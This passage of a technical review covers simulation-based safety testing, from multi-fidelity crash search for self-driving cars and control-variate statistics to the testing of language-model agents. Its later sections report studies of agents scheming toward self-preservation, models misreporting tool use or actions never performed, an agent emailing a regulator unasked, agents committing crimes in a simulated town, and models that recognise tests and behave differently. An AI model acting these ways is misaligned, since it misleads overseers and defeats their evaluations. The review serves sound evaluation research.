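Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used crashes found in a low-fidelity simulator to direct the search for crashes in a high-fidelity one. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the car's surroundings, such as the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors, and is trained to cause a crash. At each step it receives a reward of $\log P(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $P$ is the probability of the disturbance $a_t$ it chose in state $s_t$. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the program learns to find the most likely crash.

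The method first trains a program to cause a crash in the cheap simulator. It then starts the detailed simulator shortly before that crash and trains the program to cause a crash from there. Once the program succeeds, the method moves the starting point further back and repeats the training, until it reaches the beginning of the run. If the program can't cause a crash from five starting points in a row, the method rejects the original crash as spurious.

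The saving in detailed simulation varied widely. When the simpler simulator left out the car's laser-based perception system, the method needed 6,330 detailed steps to find a crash, compared with 135,000 for a search from scratch. When the simulators differed only in the length of their time steps, it needed 19,760 detailed steps instead of 44,800. It also used 25,600 steps in the simpler simulator, which made its total slightly higher than that of the search from scratch, so it saves effort only if those steps take much less computation. In NVIDIA's commercial simulator DriveSim, the method found a crash in ten hours, although the car's driving software was only a simple rule for following traffic.

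Results from a detailed simulator can also improve the search in a simpler one. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, let a learning program switch between two versions of a four-by-four grid, in which it tried to intercept the system under test. Only the detailed version included the slowing effect of puddles. The program used what it learned there to improve its model of the simpler version, where it continued to explore. Early in the search, it found up to six times as many failures per detailed run as a program that used only the detailed grid. The advantage disappeared once both programs had explored enough.

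Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, chose the scenario and the simulator together. Their program keeps a statistical estimate of how close each scenario comes to failure. For every scenario $\mathbf{e}$ and simulator $i$, it works out how much a run would be expected to reveal about the worst scenario, $\alpha_i(\mathbf{e})$, and divides this by the cost of the run, $\lambda_i$. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

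$$\frac{\alpha_i(\mathbf{e})}{\lambda_i}.$$

On three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, this reduced the number of detailed runs by 10% to 24%. The "cheap" simulators were copies of the detailed ones with added noise or rounded numbers, and the researchers assumed that a detailed run cost five times as much.

Osikowicz and colleagues applied a related method to driving. The standard version used too many low-fidelity runs early on, so they required at least one run in ten to use the highest fidelity. Their method was 16.8% more efficient than the same kind of search using only the highest fidelity. It reached dangerous scenarios sooner, but the most dangerous scenario it had found by the end was not significantly worse for the car than the one found by the highest-fidelity search.

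A simulator often has dozens of settings, so there may be thousands of possible lower-fidelity versions. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) used a program that simultaneously learned which of 16 settings it could lower in a commercial driving simulator and which scenarios tend to cause failures. During training, each scenario ran once with the full settings and once with a trial combination. A combination succeeded if both runs gave the same verdict and the reduced run took no more than a chosen fraction of the full run's time. Baheri and Kochenderfer analysed this joint search over scenarios and settings theoretically in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023).

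After training, SAVME found failures almost 18 times as fast as random testing at full detail. Each run took a quarter of the time, and was a little over four times as likely to expose a failure because the program had learned where to look. The second gain was about as large as the first and did not come from faster simulation. The overall speed-up also fell from 18 to 9 when the time limit was raised from 30% to 40%, even though the looser limit allows every combination that the stricter one does, so chance probably played a large part.

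The program learned to switch off shadows, cut the camera's view from 5,000 metres to 286, and lower the simulation rate from ten updates per second to two. At that rate, a car doing 50 km/h moves about 7 metres between updates. This may be harmless in the eight types of scenario used for training, but it would be a poor choice for testing how quickly a car reacts to a child running into the road.

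### Why more failures don't give a failure rate

In the braking scenario, 2.5% of tests ended in a confirmed failure when the search used only the lower-fidelity simulator, 21% when it used only CARLA, and 60% with SimFusion. The car and its software were the same each time. These percentages measure how well each search found failures, not how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic.

Importance sampling could correct for this only if the tester knew how likely the search was to generate each scenario. An evolutionary search has no simple formula for that probability, because every new scenario depends on the results of earlier ones.

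Using a simpler simulator to guide the search for failures in a detailed one adds its own bias. Koren and colleagues point out that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the simpler one. A search that starts from the simpler simulator's failures is less likely to find them, and an estimate of the total failure probability based on that search could be much too low. Koren and colleagues consider this acceptable because they aim to find a likely and instructive failure, not to estimate the total probability.

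A cheap simulator can agree with an expensive one almost all the time and still miss rare failures. Suppose a car fails in one of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian. A cheap simulator that gives the correct verdict in 99.999% of encounters could still miss every failure. High accuracy at each step isn't enough either, because small errors accumulate over a run. To estimate how often the cheap simulator misses failures, a tester would need to take a random sample of the scenarios that passed and rerun them in a more faithful simulator. The sample would have to be large enough to catch errors as rare as the failures themselves.

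### The detailed simulator is not the road

These comparisons treat the detailed simulator as correct. Sorokin and colleagues call a failure validated if it also occurred in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, whether or not a real car would fail. A spurious failure in CARLA therefore counts as a success for SimFusion, and a real failure that CARLA doesn't reproduce does not lower any method's score.

The reference was also less detailed than it could have been, because the researchers ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds, three times as long as the steps in its standard driving benchmark. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 2 metres in that time, twice the distance that separated a pass from a failure in the braking scenario. A shorter step might have changed some of the pass or fail results.

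This kind of gap is common. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% report some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 combine measures from more than one of four areas: what the sensors register, how the software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. The reviewers add that even combined measures don't show which discrepancy changed a verdict. Engineers can use SimFusion's 247 braking failures as a list of situations to investigate, but they would need a test track to find out how many are faults in the car.

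## Can a few real trials correct an imperfect simulator?

Testers can use a simulator that gives wrong results if they know how wrong the results are. To find out, they run some scenarios both in the simulator and in reality, then use the difference to correct the results of a much larger batch of simulated runs.

In an invented example, a delivery robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester picks 100 of those runs at random and repeats them with the real robot. In these 100 runs, the robot succeeds 84 times in the simulator and 70 times in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by about 14 points, so the corrected rate is 80 − 14 = 66%. The real trials alone would have given 70%, but these 100 runs were slightly easier than average, since the robot's simulated success rate was 84% on them and 80% overall.

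Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A more general version, the method of control variates, lets the tester decide how much weight to give the simulator:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

Here $F_i$ is the result of real trial $i$, $G_i$ is the simulated result for the same scenario, and the $G'_j$ are the results of $k$ further simulated runs. The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the robot example, and when $\beta = 0$ the estimate uses only the real trials. For any fixed $\beta$, the two simulated terms cancel on average, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is bad, though it is then less precise.

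With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right) \;\approx\; \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right) \text{ when } k \text{ is very large.}$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how well the simulated result of a trial predicts the real result of the same trial. With unlimited simulation, $n$ paired trials give as precise an estimate as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real trials alone. For 100 paired trials, that is about 526 real trials if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 133 if it is 0.5. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb and finds that it works well except with fewer than about 20 real trials.

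### Savings with cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested control variates on recorded drives reconstructed in a simulator. The researchers estimated how close the car came to another vehicle on average, using 138 intersection events with both real and simulated measurements and 781 with only simulated ones. Their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events. A perfect simulator could have raised that number to at most 919, the total number of events. The real and simulated measurements had a correlation of 0.995, probably in part because the same software drove the car in both settings, which made the simulated car unlikely to leave the recorded path.

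A more realistic simulator can take the place of the real trials. In another test, Luo and colleagues used a simulator in which other road users don't react to the car to estimate results in one where they do, which takes more compute. The correlation between the two was 0.79 for average deviation from a reference path near long vehicles, and 350 paired runs gave as precise an estimate as 715 runs of the reactive simulator alone. But the correlation was only 0.43 for whether the time to collision at an intersection fell below one second, which is a measure closer to safety.

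The researchers compared how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands in simulation and in reality. The correlation over 200 paired trials was 0.07, so the simulated results barely predicted the real ones. They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated result and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper equates this gain to 38% more real trials, but that figure leaves out the trials used to train the model. The variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

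Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their method, SureSim, works as follows:

1. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph.
2. They ran the policy on the real objects and on the models, from matching starting positions. Each run got a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a grasp.
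3. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly shifted positions, because a single run is a noisy prediction.
4. They ran the policy on hundreds of further 3D models that had no real counterpart.
5. They corrected the simulated average with $\beta = 1$ and calculated a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples.

They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general robot model they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials, and the figures are averages over 100 random selections.

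| Policy | Correlation between paired trials | Average real score | Average simulated score | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Just over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Just over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | None |

According to the formula, a correlation of 0.70 should save about half the real trials. SureSim saved about a quarter, probably because an interval with a guarantee for small samples has to be wider. The guarantee still has some value, because Badithela and colleagues also tested the intervals from *Sim2Val* on artificial data and found that, with many simulated runs, they could miss the true value more often than they should.

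In the last row of the table, the simulator would have made the estimate worse. The difference between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, twice the variance of the real scores. A tester can check for this before running thousands of simulations, but a small sample gives only a rough answer. With 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.81, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two such correlations apart.

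### A good ranking doesn't imply a good correction

Studies of video simulators report correlations of up to 0.989, but these compare the average scores of several policies. The correlation between paired trials is a different measure, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on the other.

A simulator could ignore the scene and decide every run by a coin toss weighted by the policy's true success rate. Over enough runs, it would rank the policies perfectly, and the correlation between simulated and real average scores would be 1. But it couldn't predict which trials would fail, so the correlation between paired simulated and real trials would be 0, and it wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

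Conversely, when policies are nearly equal, a simulator can rank them wrongly and still be very useful once real trials correct it. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 81% and 82% of real trials. The simulator wrongly passes 2% of the first policy's trials, makes no mistakes about the second, and wrongly fails 2% of the third's. Its success rates are therefore 82%, 81% and 80%, which reverses the order. Yet for each policy, the correlation between real and simulated results in paired trials is at least 0.93, so each paired trial would be worth at least eight unpaired ones.

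Similar averages don't guarantee a useful correction either. π0 scored 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation from the three easier positions, but the simulation did not predict which trials would go badly.

### Why rare failures are the hard case

Now suppose a robot does something dangerous in 1% of real trials. The simulator catches 20% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of the safe runs. In 10,000 trials, it would catch 20 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 99 safe runs. It would classify 98% of the trials correctly, but five out of six of its warnings would be false.

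Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, derive the correlation for yes-or-no outcomes like these. If $p$ is the real failure rate, $c$ the share of failures caught and $a$ the share of safe runs flagged, then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(c-a)^2\,p(1-p)}{g(1-g)}, \qquad g = pc + (1-p)a.$$

In this example, $\rho$ is about 0.17 and $\rho^2$ about 0.03. Even with unlimited simulation, the tester saves only 3% of the real trials. The same formula gives the savings for other simulators:

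| Real failure rate | Failures caught | Safe runs flagged | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 0.17 | 3% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.84 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.6% |

The last row shows that even a simulator that catches most failures becomes nearly useless as failures get rarer, unless its false alarms get rarer too.

These savings also assume the best value of $\beta$, which is about 0.16 in the first row. With $\beta = 1$, the correction makes the estimate less precise, because the simulator is wrong in 179 of the 10,000 trials and only 100 trials are real failures. In that case, 100 paired trials would be worth about 55 ordinary real ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a similar limit for a more common outcome. If the outcome occurs 10% of the time, the predictions help only if they are wrong in fewer than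 about 9.5% of cases.

But the tester doesn't know the best $\beta$ and has to estimate it from the paired trials. With 100 trials and a failure rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Suppose exactly one trial fails, and the simulator also flags one safe run as a failure. Whether the simulator looks excellent or worthless then depends on that one trial. The sample correlation is 0.70 if the simulator caught the failure and −0.01 if it missed it, compared with a true value of 0.17.

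Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when this uncertainty outweighs the benefit of using the simulator. If the data are normally distributed and $\beta$ is estimated from $n$ real trials, adding the simulator improves on the real trials alone only if the correlation is greater than $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is about 0.24 with 20 trials and 0.10 with 100. Failures aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide for them. The tester may not notice when the simulator hasn't helped, because the usual confidence interval narrows whether or not the estimate has improved. Mani and colleagues recommend estimating $\beta$ from half of the trials, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves.

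A predictive model can still help with rare events if the tester can observe enough of them. Iyanda and Arief studied overloads in a simulated power grid, where a compute-intensive simulator stood in for reality and a trained model predicted overloads from the weather and the demand forecast. Their best model removed 60% to 64% of the variance at failure rates from one in a thousand down to one in a million, but it had to be trained on extreme days. The same kind of model trained on ordinary days removed 34% at one in a thousand, 5% at one in 10,000, and none at lower rates.

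Each of these estimates also used about 20 overloads, which took 20 million runs of the high-fidelity simulator at the lowest overload rate. With only about two overloads, the correction could increase the variance. The robot that fails in 1% of trials would need about 2,000 real trials to produce 20 failures. Few laboratories can run that many, and doing so would risk the dangerous failures that simulation was meant to avoid.

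### Doing without matched pairs

Recreating every real trial in a simulator is often impractical. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *Sim2Val*, replaces the matching simulated run with a model that predicts the result from a description or picture of the scene. The model can be trained on data from simulations, earlier software versions or another country's roads. Real trials then correct its errors.

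In one test, which used a closed-loop simulator in place of real roads, the model learned from 1,000 evaluations of each of five earlier driving policies. This reduced the variance of the estimate for a new policy by 38.4%, so 200 evaluations gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the model. For a policy developed in the United States and moved to Germany, the reduction was 15% to 20%. Luo and colleagues estimated average performance in these tests and left rare, severe outcomes to future work.

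Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a different way. For every possible failure rate $\mu$, they imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that $\mu$ is wrong. Before each real trial, the simulated results determine the stake, $\lambda_t$. The real outcome $y_t$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then settles the bet:

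$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - \mu)\right].$$

If $\mu$ is the true failure rate, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The tester therefore rules out every $\mu$ for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which widen the interval but can't make it invalid. The tester can also check the result after every trial and stop at any time.

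On average, Chen and Weng's intervals were 51.6% narrower than those from the methods they compared against, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. These results don't show that detailed simulation is worth the money, because when they replayed old robot tests, their "simulators" were made-up probability distributions. The gains there can't have come from modelling the robot well.

Better simulators also can't help when no real trial fails. The gambler can't bet more than he has, so $\lambda_t$ can't go below $-1/(1-\mu)$. The largest allowed bet multiplies his money by $1/(1-\mu)$ after each safe trial. After $n$ safe trials he has $(1-\mu)^{-n}$ dollars, which reaches 20 only if $(1-\mu)^n \le 0.05$. The $3/n$ rule for real trials without a simulator comes from the same condition. After 100 safe trials, a failure rate of 2.9% still can't be ruled out.

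### The real trials must come from the conditions of use

All of these methods assume that the real trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that testers often collect "interesting" or dangerous cases instead. Convenience can also bias the sample. The simulator in the earlier example treats every road as dry and gives 1 collision per 10,000 runs instead of 1.9. If the team runs its paired trials on a dry test track, it will find no error, and the estimate will stay at 1.

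The additional simulated runs must also come from the same conditions. In SureSim, these runs used 3D models from an existing collection, because nobody had thousands of real objects with matching models. In the test with four starting positions, π0 scored 0.77 in simulation on these models and 0.82 on models of the real objects. SureSim's correction assumes the gap arose because the real objects were easier than average, so it lowers the estimate of the real score by almost five points. This is right if both sets represent the same kinds of objects, but if the collection simply contains more awkward shapes, the correction introduces an error that the confidence interval doesn't cover. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the two sets were comparable.

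The correction also applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so an updated version needs its own real trials. *X4Val* trains its predictive model on old results, but still corrects that model with trials of the current version.

Testers can stage dangerous situations if they account for it afterwards, and Luo and colleagues suggest treating this as importance sampling. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of ordinary trials but in 20% of trials where a person reaches across the table. Staging this hazard 100 times with a dummy arm would then produce about 20 failures, compared with about one in 100 ordinary trials. If the simulator still catches 20% of failures and flags 1% of safe runs, its saving rises from 3% to about 13%. As with any importance sampling, estimating the failure rate in ordinary use then requires testers to know how often people reach across the table and to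 include other hazards.

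## What is lost when an AI agent's software surroundings are simulated?

A language-model agent's environment consists of files, tools, websites, users and other agents. Nearly all of it except the users is already software, but there can still be reasons to simulate it. Yang points out that even digital environments can be expensive. An agent that develops machine-learning models has to load data, train a model and try again, which can take hours. Other agents act quickly, but running them in live accounts is unsafe and raises privacy problems.

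Testers therefore use three main substitutes, often in combination:

| Method | Main cost | What it reproduces well | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in an isolated container | Engineers must build and maintain each setting | The effects of each command | People, live websites, anything nobody installed |
| A language model that invents tool responses | A model call for every response | Any situation a tester can describe | Keeping track of what has changed |
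| Replay of recorded use | Access to private records | What users actually ask for | Events after the new system departs from the record |

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) describes a container-based test whose 356 tasks give agents real tools, such as a command line and a browser, inside an isolated environment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 safety benchmarks, of which only five use containers or live systems.

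Even with real software, testers choose which parts of the world to include, and a small choice can change the result. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hopman and colleagues measured how often agents schemed, for example by trying to preserve themselves or acquire resources. Removing one tool from the environment cut the rate from 59% to 3%. To estimate how often a deployed agent would scheme, a tester has to know which tools the agent will have.

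### Tools that a language model makes up

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early simulator of this kind. A language model writes what each of the agent's commands would probably have returned, and no command actually runs. According to Li and colleagues, finding failures this way took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours using real tools. A check confirmed 68.8% of the failures as real-world risks, so nearly a third may have been spurious. The check covered only failures that ToolEmu had found, so it couldn't measure how many were missed.

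In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared simulated tool responses with real ones. They ran the actual code for 400 tool calls from 167 software environments, then asked seven language models to predict each tool's reply and every change to the stored data. Each model received the code and the complete starting data, so it didn't have to remember earlier steps.

The models almost always left the data unchanged when a call changed nothing, but when a call did change something, they got the new data exactly right only 10% to 23% of the time. Their replies were often correct even when the data was wrong. GLM-5, for example, gave the right reply in 82% of the cases where data changed and the right data in 21%.

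A simulated tool can hide a safety failure if it gives the right reply but doesn't update its records correctly. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account by mistake. The simulated tool answers "deleted", as the real one would, but leaves the account in its records. The agent sees no sign that anything is wrong, and an assessor who inspects the records finds no harm, so the test misses the failure.

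The scoring was strict, however, and counted a wrong timestamp as an error even though no model could know the time without running the code. The main tests were also run with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The experiment therefore shows that plausible replies can contain wrong data, but not how often this would change a safety verdict.

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by writing the simulated tool as an ordinary program. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares such programs with real personal apps, starting both from the same state. On two measures of textual similarity to the real apps' responses, the programs scored about three times as high as a simpler simulator. The simpler simulator tended to return generic error messages instead of the app's own codes. An agent may respond very differently to "something went wrong" than to "you do not have permission".

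In a small direct comparison, using real or simulated tools made little difference. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with both kinds of tool and measured one failure, a confident answer without any successful tool call. It occurred in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that chance could explain, though GPT-4.1 showed a larger gap of 8.8 percentage points. The experiment is weak evidence about harms that depend on a tool's response, because this failure hardly depends on what the tools return. In 23 of the 33 task pairs where the results differed, the models had already diverged over whether to call a tool at all.

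### Replaying what users really asked

Testers can avoid inventing situations by starting from recorded ones. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which they had removed identifying details. For each new model, they did the following:

1. They picked random user messages from conversations with an earlier model and deleted everything that came afterwards.
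2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. An automated audit looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders counted the known kinds.
4. The resulting rates served as forecasts, which the researchers compared with the rates in real use after release.

Since the sample is random, situations come up about as often as they did in real use, as estimating a failure rate requires.

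For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the subset of cases where the researchers could also use OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though a high correlation is easier to reach when the rates differ widely. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall as the predictions, partly because many rates hardly changed.

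The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The users and the model then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the artificial environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference in how they generated responses, which they have since fixed.

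Replay is also likely to miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. It regenerates only one response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to that response. In early trials, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials concerned ordinary chat.

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and its first unusual action takes it off the recorded path. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 recorded tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A language model invented the tool responses, with help from the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past responses and read-only network access. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one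 as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A simulation that looks real to GPT-5.4 may still get the underlying data wrong. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in the real and simulated runs, which is more reassuring.

### Simulated users are too easy to work with

Many agent tests also use a language model to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language models in this role with 451 real people, who played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks.

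The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave all their details at once, rarely seemed unsure and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The researchers call this an "easy mode", because agents succeeded more often than with people. The best model scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

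The effect on task outcomes was smaller for some simulators. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. The average gap between the closest simulator and the people was 9.6 percentage points, not much larger than the 8.1 points between groups of people. The gap for GPT-5.1 was 17.2 points.

In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in four countries, simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so testers can't correct the error by subtracting a constant. The simulated users were also a poorer substitute for some groups, including speakers of Indian English.

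*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) identifies another omission: the usual simulated customer can't abandon the goal in its instructions. A test of whether a sales agent puts undue pressure on people would reveal little if the customers had to continue whatever the agent did.

### What happens later, and who else is there

Most agent tests end after one task. The start-up Emergence AI instead ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, as Angelo reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026). Each town had ten agents, more than 120 tools, scarce resources and laws against theft and deception. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of models.

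| Model | Crimes | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Ran for 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All agents dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Ended after seven days because agents neglected their survival |

Crime totals alone are misleading. Gemini's town had more crimes than Grok's mainly because it lasted longer, and both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's town had nearly as few crimes as Claude's, but it collapsed on day seven, which a one-day test could not have shown.

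The simulation's creators concluded that agents start to explore the limits of their rules over long periods. That may be true, but they ran each model only once, and totals don't show whether behaviour got worse with time. Researchers would need repeated runs and daily figures to separate the effect of duration from that of the setting.

An agent can also fail on long runs because of how its memory is managed. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent may stop asking. Li and colleagues report that this has led to destructive actions in real use, yet none of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed tests for this failure.

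Simulated computer networks may leave out the people who defend real ones. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 40% of runs. In a company, security staff might notice the intrusion and disconnect the machine, so the success rate could be much lower. A test without defenders would then overstate the danger from attacks. It could also miss an agent's refusal to stop when ordered, because nobody in the simulation gives that order.

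Some consequences appear only after the test is over. For example, an agent might fix a fault by giving every employee access to a confidential folder. The task succeeds, but the folder's contents leak a month later. Extending every test by a month would be impractical, but the tester can record the change in access rights as itself a harm. This requires the tester to think of the harm in advance.

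### When the system recognises a test

A simulation that reproduces the task correctly can still mislead if the model notices that the setting is artificial and behaves differently. Exactly matching everything the model observes would prevent this, but agent tests don't achieve that. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases and in 0.5% of cases it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%, less than half the true rate.

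Researchers can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, or show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the first method as giving a rough lower limit on how often models notice a test, because a model can notice without writing it down. They treat the second as giving a rough upper limit, because a model can spot a test when asked without having thought about it during the task.

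When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seemed to drive many of these judgements. The model explicitly mentioned being tested much less often in its own reasoning, doing so in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

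Some developers now routinely compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) finds that the Beam model did so about as often in the developers' safety tests as in real use, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that the model may have noticed it was being tested even when it didn't say so.

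Better simulation can remove only some of the clues that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model recognising a test from its environment and recognising it from the task. If nobody yet trusts AI systems with a certain high-stakes job, a model given that job could reasonably suspect a test, even in a flawless copy of a real office.

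#### Making the test more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve Petri, the tool in which an auditor model invents the situation. Their auditor drafts four versions of each action. A copy of the system under test criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. To test this, they showed the system a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the simulation were perfect, the system would choose it half the time.

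| System under test | Simulated transcript wins, ordinary Petri | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the simulation more than 90% of the time. For coding tasks, the researchers also placed the system inside real coding-agent software, with its usual instructions and tool descriptions. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but the other models stayed at 3% or below. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

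Greater realism changed which failures appeared. In ordinary Petri tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. This tended to happen when the auditor gave it proof of wrongdoing, bluntly ordered it to stand down and left it no human to contact. These three conditions never occurred together in the realistic tests, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. The scores of the other three models rose. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but it more often went along when the same harm was part of routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed.

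These changes don't show the effect of recognition alone, because the realistic tests were also longer and less blunt, and they sometimes drifted away from the behaviour the tester wanted to study.

Realism also uses computing that could go to a longer search. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave ordinary Petri 235 turns instead of 30, which used about as much computing as the new method, it found more concerning behaviour but in less realistic situations. Someone looking for faults might prefer the longer search, but someone who wants to know whether the behaviour would occur in use has more reason to choose realism.

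#### Does recognition change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change what a model believes about the setting without changing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several, and their results conflict. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed reasoning about being tested and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most. Other researchers have found only a correlation between mentioning a test and behaving more safely.

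The same paper describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. They found cases where it added the hints without mentioning a test in its reasoning. So a model can recognise a test and act on that without its reasoning showing it, at least when someone has trained it to behave differently in tests.

Training a model against misbehaviour can make its test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, in which case the improvement would be smaller in real use. But recognising a test may not always make a model look safer, and no published figure provides a general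 correction.

### Could a modest simulated world be enough?

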